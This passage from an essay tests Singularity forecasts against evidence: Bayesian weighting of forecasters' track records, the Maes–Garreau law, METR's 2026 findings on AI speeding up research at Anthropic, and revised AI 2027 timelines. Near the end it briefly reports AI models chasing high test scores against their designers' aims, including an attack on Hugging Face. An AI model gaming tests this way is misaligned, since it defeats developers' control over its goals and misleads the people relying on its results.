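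In *Googling the Future*, Horner complains that Kurzweil ignores the long history of technological forecasts that came to nothing, and that he writes about what "will" happen without even a cautious "may". He also thinks Kurzweil has mistaken a trend that may be temporary and local for a law of history. These are useful warnings, but Horner also calls technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent" because he thinks the whole enterprise is logically flawed. However, sceptics also forecast technology when they say that computing will run into a limit, and so do governments when they decide how many power stations to build.

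### How much a bad record should move a reader

A reader can use Bayes's rule to work out how much weight to give a forecaster's record. She states her belief in a claim as odds, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader gives a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that within ten years machines will do AI research better than people. She then sees measurements that are 18 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, which brings her odds to 18 to 9, or a 67 per cent chance. A forecaster then tells her that the claim is true. A careful forecaster might say so in 80 per cent of the cases where it is true and 20 per cent of those where it is false, so his statement would multiply her odds by four. A forecaster with a poor record might say so in 80 per cent of the true cases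 and 64 per cent of the false ones, so his statement would multiply her odds by only 1.25.

| What the reader hears | Her belief without the measurements | Her belief with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 10% | 67% |
| A careful forecaster | 31% | 89% |
| A forecaster with a poor record | 12% | 71% |
| A forecaster who always says "soon" | 10% | 67% |

When a critic exposes a forecaster's poor record, a reader who has no measurements and had thought the forecaster careful becomes much less confident in the claim, dropping from 31 per cent to 12. A reader with measurements drops from 89 per cent to 71 and still thinks the claim is probably true. Even if the forecaster would say "soon" whatever the facts were, readers who learn this only return to the confidence they would have had if they had never heard of him. His forecast would count against the claim only if he were more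 likely to make it when the claim was false, and a wish to live forever doesn't have that effect.

Critics could instead attack the starting figure of 10 per cent. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates people have predicted for the end of the world. Laplace's rule gives the next attempt after *n* failures in a row a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success, which here is 1 in 202. Starting from that figure, the same measurements would raise the reader's estimate to only 8 per cent.

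The list of failed apocalyptic predictions is weak evidence against the Singularity, because most of its entries come from Jewish, Christian and Muslim prophecy, and the failure of predictions based on scripture is little evidence about predictions based on benchmark scores. The list also could not include a correct prediction that everyone would die, because nobody would be left to record it.

Failed predictions of human-level AI make a fairer comparison. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, counted 15 of them. Laplace's rule then gives a starting probability of 1 in 17, which rises to 53 per cent after taking the measurements into account. This is still too harsh, because the 15 failures are not independent trials. They share one cause, which is that nobody had built such a machine by the predicted dates.

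A forecaster's reputation therefore matters most to people who have nothing else to judge the forecast by. It also matters when the forecaster or his employer decides which measurements the public may see, because anyone who doubts him then has reason to doubt the evidence too.

### Replies to the charge of religion

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that academics resisted the idea of the Singularity partly because it seemed speculative, and he called their resistance a shame. He restated Good's reasoning as a set of premises: human-level AI will exist before long (by which he meant within centuries), more capable AI will follow soon after, and vastly superhuman AI soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and the story's resemblance to Revelation does not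 show which one is.

Critics might answer that "soon after" sounds right to us only because we already know the plot. That could be true, but they would need to show that readers who don't know the plot find the premise less convincing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a blunter reply in a 2007 post, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence". He argued that a fool who says the sun is shining doesn't make it dark outside, so critics have to answer the best arguments for an idea rather than point to its silliest believers. This holds for people like Singler's students, whose views on heaven or suffering have no effect on computer hardware. It holds less well when belief is treated as testimony. If many sober people had studied a claim and only wishful people believed it, their wishfulness would be a reason for doubt.

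Eden also complains that critics often attack the plots of films. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent AI sends robots to hunt people down, whereas nearly everyone who writes carefully about the danger expects machines that are indifferent to us. If he is right, the serious warnings lack the war between good and evil that Geraci and Robinson list among the features of an apocalypse. But this does not answer Geraci's reading of Moravec and Kurzweil, because he took his parallels from their books.

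### Do forecasters expect it in their own lifetimes?

If people believe in the Singularity because they want to escape death, they should tend to expect it shortly before they would otherwise die. In 2007 Kevin Kelly named this tendency the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions that people would download their minds into computers, and had compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two matched for every person. However, Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data. Kelly did a small search himself and found only that many people expect the Singularity within their lifetimes.

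Armstrong and Sotala used a much larger collection, gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 of these predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. Twelve of the 55, or 22 per cent, put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. If the 55 predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected deaths, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year band.

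AI Impacts tested the law in another way. If everybody expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in ten, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. In the institute's collection the correlation was −0.017. Older people expected AI only very slightly sooner, and age accounted for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in waiting time.

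Both tests concern human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that the law might still apply to predictions of uploading and the Singularity, which could save lives. The two best-known forecasters don't fit the law neatly. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so Maes's version of the law would have had him predict 2018, but he chose 2045, when he will be 97. Vinge (1944–2024) expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, when he would have been between about 60 and 86.

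Another way to check for wishful thinking, AI Impacts suggests, is to see whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Some of the shortest forecasts now come from people who dread the result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, as saying in November that he was "scared, sad, and angry" because an intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027. Fear and the wish to be doing important work can also bias people, but the hope of living forever doesn't explain his date.

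Armstrong and Sotala did find a different habit. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 failed predictions followed much the same pattern. Someone who chooses such a date can claim that their work will soon matter, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that predictions by experts looked just like those by everyone else, turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for experts, only one for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. That column marked 62 predictions as resting on expert authority, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

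Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by occupation. Of the predictions by people working on AGI, 54 per cent put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. Only 8 per cent of the AGI group's predictions put it more than 75 years away, compared with 23 per cent of the other researchers'. Grace's correction doesn't affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which didn't use the faulty column. The new figures suggest that people who choose to work on AGI think it will arrive sooner than other AI researchers do, as one would also expect from the self-selection among Anthropic's staff.

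### How Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates have fared

I. J. Good predicted that engineers would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and they didn't. Vinge's forecast is harder to judge. By 2023, when his thirty years ran out, nobody had created an intelligence that surpassed human intelligence in general, and the human era has not ended since. But he also said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, so the forecast has a few years left. He said that if it failed, computer performance would level off early in the twenty-first century, but the price of computation kept falling.

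Kurzweil has two predictions for 2029. The easier one is that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is human. Chatbots can already pass short versions of it. The harder one is that AI will do everything any human can. As Mother Jones notes, the leading models are already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. They have further to go in AI research itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that outside reviewers had found AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

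Armstrong and Sotala explained in 2012 why such dates are hard to get right. Experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who predict AI decades ahead never do. Insight is also much harder to predict than "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money. They objected that forecasters who predicted human-level AI from faster chips had not shown that it could be built without new insights. As an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, they gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that one of Anthropic's mathematicians had announced a proof made with Claude, the company's AI.

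Some executives have announced the singularity early. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity". That June, Sam Altman said we were past it and that "the takeoff has started". The paper takes crossing the event horizon to mean building a machine that can improve itself without human help. By that standard Altman spoke too soon, because his own company, OpenAI, still hopes to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

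### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's loop can begin modestly, with AI that helps people build the next AI. The best evidence of this comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, four researchers from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

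The Rationalist blogger thezvi quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers compared scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and they attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI. They tentatively put AI's share at 80 per cent, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

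| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Times the earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise its researchers) | thezvi |
| Benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | thezvi |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 | Lorica |

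All of these figures are above 1, but 1.1 would hardly be noticeable and 2.9 would be extraordinary.

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them much more than this. The Indian Express reports that those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they are right, something other than their effort must be limiting the company's progress, such as waiting for experiments to finish. But they may be overestimating, as people often do when a tool takes over the part of the job they can see.

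METR (2026) had earlier tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Economists often model output as a product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its share of the work. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and she produces eight times as much code, her total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Every model that METR tried gave a factor of more than 2. These estimates assume that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which is a large assumption for AI-written code.

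Readers can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of what its researchers had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would have shown competitors how to go faster and would have increased the danger. He may be right, but without that evidence readers have to rely on the reputation of the people involved.

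METR does not take payment from AI companies, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Mother Jones adds that one of the report's co-authors declined a job that Anthropic offered during the project, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees.

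Anthropic's behaviour doesn't quite fit the usual suspicion of hype. METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A firm that wanted to impress investors with the Singularity story had a reason to overstate the acceleration, especially with a share sale coming, but it also had a reason to understate it, since crossing a safety threshold can bring obligations and bad publicity.

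Later in November, OpenAI published more detailed data about itself. On a measure similar to METR's, it found that its rate of progress had increased only slightly, even though many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Mother Jones treats this as support for people who take AI seriously but doubt a runaway explosion. Much recent progress came from huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue, and gains on tests don't always appear in real work.

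People who hold this view can still expect AI to transform society and to surpass humans in many fields. They accept some acceleration but don't expect the sudden break that makes the story resemble an apocalypse. METR's finding doesn't rule out their view, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and as Lorica notes, it is unclear how well the result carries over to more complicated work.

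### A verdict from November 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi gave the most confident verdict against the intelligence explosion, calling it a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble. He wrote that there had been "exactly zero instances" of one in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea. He argued that human researchers had made every major advance in model design and that progress came from growing budgets.

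El Louadi's paper went out of date almost immediately. By METR's account, the acceleration at Anthropic had begun around October 2025, and growth in training compute does not explain it. He is still right that no system has kept improving itself without people. But the sixty years are weaker evidence than he thinks, because Good's loop can't start until a machine can design machines about as well as people can. They suggest that the loop is hard to start, but reveal very little about how fast it would run.

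One of his measurements is also misleading. He shows that annual gains on a well-known test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold, and he takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. The maximum score is 100, so a model that already scores about 90 can't gain 16 points, however much it improves.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a more careful sceptical paper from January 2026, accepts that more resources can speed up the search for better models. It argues that the search becomes real self-improvement only if the system tests each change against a standard that tracks genuine ability, and if successful changes make it better at finding and testing the next ones. The paper proposes comparing models that train on their own output with systems that look for underlying mechanisms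 and check them independently, giving both the same data and computing budget. A critic who proposes such an experiment can find out that he was wrong much more easily than one who says only that the prediction sounds like a religion.

### Forecasters who changed their dates

Kermode thought that people calculate a new date when a prophecy fails because they still need an ending. The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts repeatedly, but before the predicted dates passed and in both directions. The scenario had AI taking over most of the coding in early 2027. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date had moved to late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

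*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's date forward to the middle of 2028. One reason was that he now thought the length of coding tasks AI could do, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates very little but admitted that the method had "huge weaknesses", including uncertainty about what length of task, if any, would amount to full automation.

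After METR's report they moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches that level when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones with no AI. They estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This roughly agrees with METR's figures, since 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. It would put the company five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

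Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. The surprise supports their general view that AI is advancing fast, but it counts against their skill at predicting how fast. They say that the model was wrong and list possible reasons. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. A simple extrapolation of the help staff reported getting from AI gave mid-2028.

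Other forecasters also revised their timelines in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported in August that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year had not come. The length of task that AI could handle was doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about 210, but without the large jumps he had considered. He then expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's estimate was well above that.

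People who simply needed an ending at a comfortable distance would have no reason to shift their dates back and then forward again when new measurements came in. But the forecasters may all be shifting together. Mother Jones describes the people who warn of catastrophe as a small world, in which two of the most prominent, Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. If five careful forecasters were independent and each multiplied a reader's odds by four, together they would multiply those odds by 1,024. If all five changed their minds because they had read the same report, their agreement would add little to the evidence in that report.

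The forecasters don't all agree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the normal expectation. He also writes that past predictive failures "are not what is important", because what matters is what happens next. That is sensible advice for someone making plans, but for an outsider who can't see the redacted evidence, the forecasters' past failures are among the few things to go on.

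### What people have measured and what they haven't

Kurzweil's claim about acceleration has the most data behind it. People can track the price of computation over decades and the scores of AI models over several years, and METR's figures suggest that the scores recently began to rise faster. But these data don't show that technology as a whole is speeding up, or rule out Horner's worry that a trend may be temporary, since budgets can't keep multiplying forever.

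Some measurements support the first round of Good's loop. But an explosion requires each round of improvement to come faster than the last, so a company that doubled its speed once and then stayed at that speed would never reach one. METR's researchers saw nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and weren't confident. The public can't judge their reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

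Nobody has measured Vinge's opaque wall, but someone could try by scoring forecasts made one, two and five years ahead and checking whether their accuracy was declining. The AI Futures Project's miss over three months could be a sign that foresight is getting shorter, but a poor model could also explain it.

Evidence for the unhappy ending is partial. AI models have sometimes pursued high scores on tests at the expense of what their designers wanted, most prominently in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that Mother Jones mentions. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers can't fully choose a system's goals, but it doesn't show that such a system could or would kill everyone.

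There is nothing like METR's report for immortality by uploading. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not a working copy of a mind. Even if a perfect working copy were made, no benchmark could settle whether the person had survived or only acquired a duplicate. Faster AI research might well speed up brain research, which is a reason to expect an earlier answer about uploading, but not necessarily a positive one.
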